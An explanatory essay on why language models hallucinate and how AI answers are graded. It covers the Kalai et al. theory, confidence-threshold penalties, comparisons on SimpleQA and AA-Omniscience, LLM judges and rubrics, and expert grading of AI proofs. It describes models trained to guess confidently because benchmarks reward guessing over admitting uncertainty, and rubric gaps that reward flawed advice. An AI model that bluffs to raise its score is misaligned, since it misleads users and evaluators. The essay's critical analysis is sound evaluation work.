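*V* is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V / E is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model puts on statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. If the classifier gets 10% of the statements wrong, the share of generated statements that are false will be at least about 19% minus δ.

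Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only those it has seen. The theory estimates that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate is based on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen only once to estimate how much has not been seen at all.

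The result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. But it would predict ordinary text poorly, whereas pretraining rewards accurate prediction of it.

Later training could teach a model to admit what it does not know, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The accuracy reward used to train R1-Zero likewise gave an honest refusal no more credit than a wrong answer.

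They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The paper's text gives 2, which does not fit the formula.) A guess at 50% confidence then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average, instead of +0.5 under ordinary grading, so the model should say "I don't know". At 90% confidence, an answer scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the model should give it. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score.

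The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In an article about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score −201 per 100 questions, compared with −56 for the newer model.

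Artificial Analysis adopted a similar idea in November 2025 with AA-Omniscience, which deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. On a scale from −100 to 100, only three of the models initially tested scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. These scores show that leading models at the time often answered when they should have abstained. They do not give the error rate of current models in everyday use, because the questions were hard and models have improved since.

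The proposed penalty for wrong answers makes a faulty answer key more harmful. If a share *e* of the recorded answers is wrong and the penalty is 3, a model that answers every question correctly scores an average of (1 − e) − 3e, or 1 − 4e, per question. If all the errors in the original FrontierMath had been wrong recorded answers, this average would have been −0.68, and a perfect model would have scored higher by answering nothing.

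The method also requires the model to know how confident it should be. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Their explanation for why models keep guessing is less certain than their theorem about pretraining. Benchmarks may encourage developers to build models that guess, but developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers before the benchmarks change.

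### Judging work that has no answer key

A question with no known answer can still have a reliable check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and asked AI systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, which can check any proof without a known answer, provided that the formal statement is right. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%).

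A proof checker cannot judge an essay, a business plan or medical advice, so developers often use a rubric instead. Someone writes a list of criteria, a language model decides which ones a response meets, and the response earns points for each one it meets. *FUSE* (2026) cites reinforcement learning with rubrics as one of several ways imperfect verification has become part of training. A rubric divides a vague question, such as whether medical advice is good, into narrower ones that are easier to judge consistently, such as whether it gives the right dose and lists the warning signs. But the rubric covers only what its writer thought of. If it doesn't mention drug interactions, advice that overlooks a dangerous combination can earn full marks, and training will not discourage the omission.

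The judge may also apply the rubric wrongly. The best evidence on how often judges err comes from subjects that have right answers. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a judge chosen at random from eight language models accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such judgements raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53%, because many wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, however, the majority vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

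A way of judging answers that works well in one subject may work poorly in another. Choosing answers by a score called Weaver, which combines the outputs of several judges and reward models, gave a right answer for 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 81% for ordinary judges. On GPQA, the figure was only about 43%, lower than for a single judge. Researchers could discover this only because both problem sets have recorded answers. *FUSE* proposes a way to combine verifiers without labelled examples, but checking how well the combination works on a new kind of task still requires some trusted judgements.

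Those judgements usually come from experts, who are slow and don't always agree. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where mathematicians graded proofs written by AI systems. Grading a single proof normally takes half a year or more. The mathematicians accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. Harvard FAS reports that a few solutions were correct and new, while others were correct but strange or clunky. If experts can differ over a proof, their verdicts on an essay or a plan, where correctness is less clear, will be a less stable target for training.

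Research is harder to judge than a proof because the question, the methods and the interpretation all matter. Suppose an agent compares a new training method with an old one, its code runs without errors, and the new method scores higher. If the agent trained for longer with the new method, the improvement may come from the extra training. The conclusion of the agent's paper could then be unsupported even if every number in the paper is accurate.

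An agent can check whether its code runs by executing it, but no program can check whether an experiment answers the question or whether the finding is worth reporting. A researcher who has already worked on the same question may be able to judge both, but there would be no such researcher for a question that nobody has studied.
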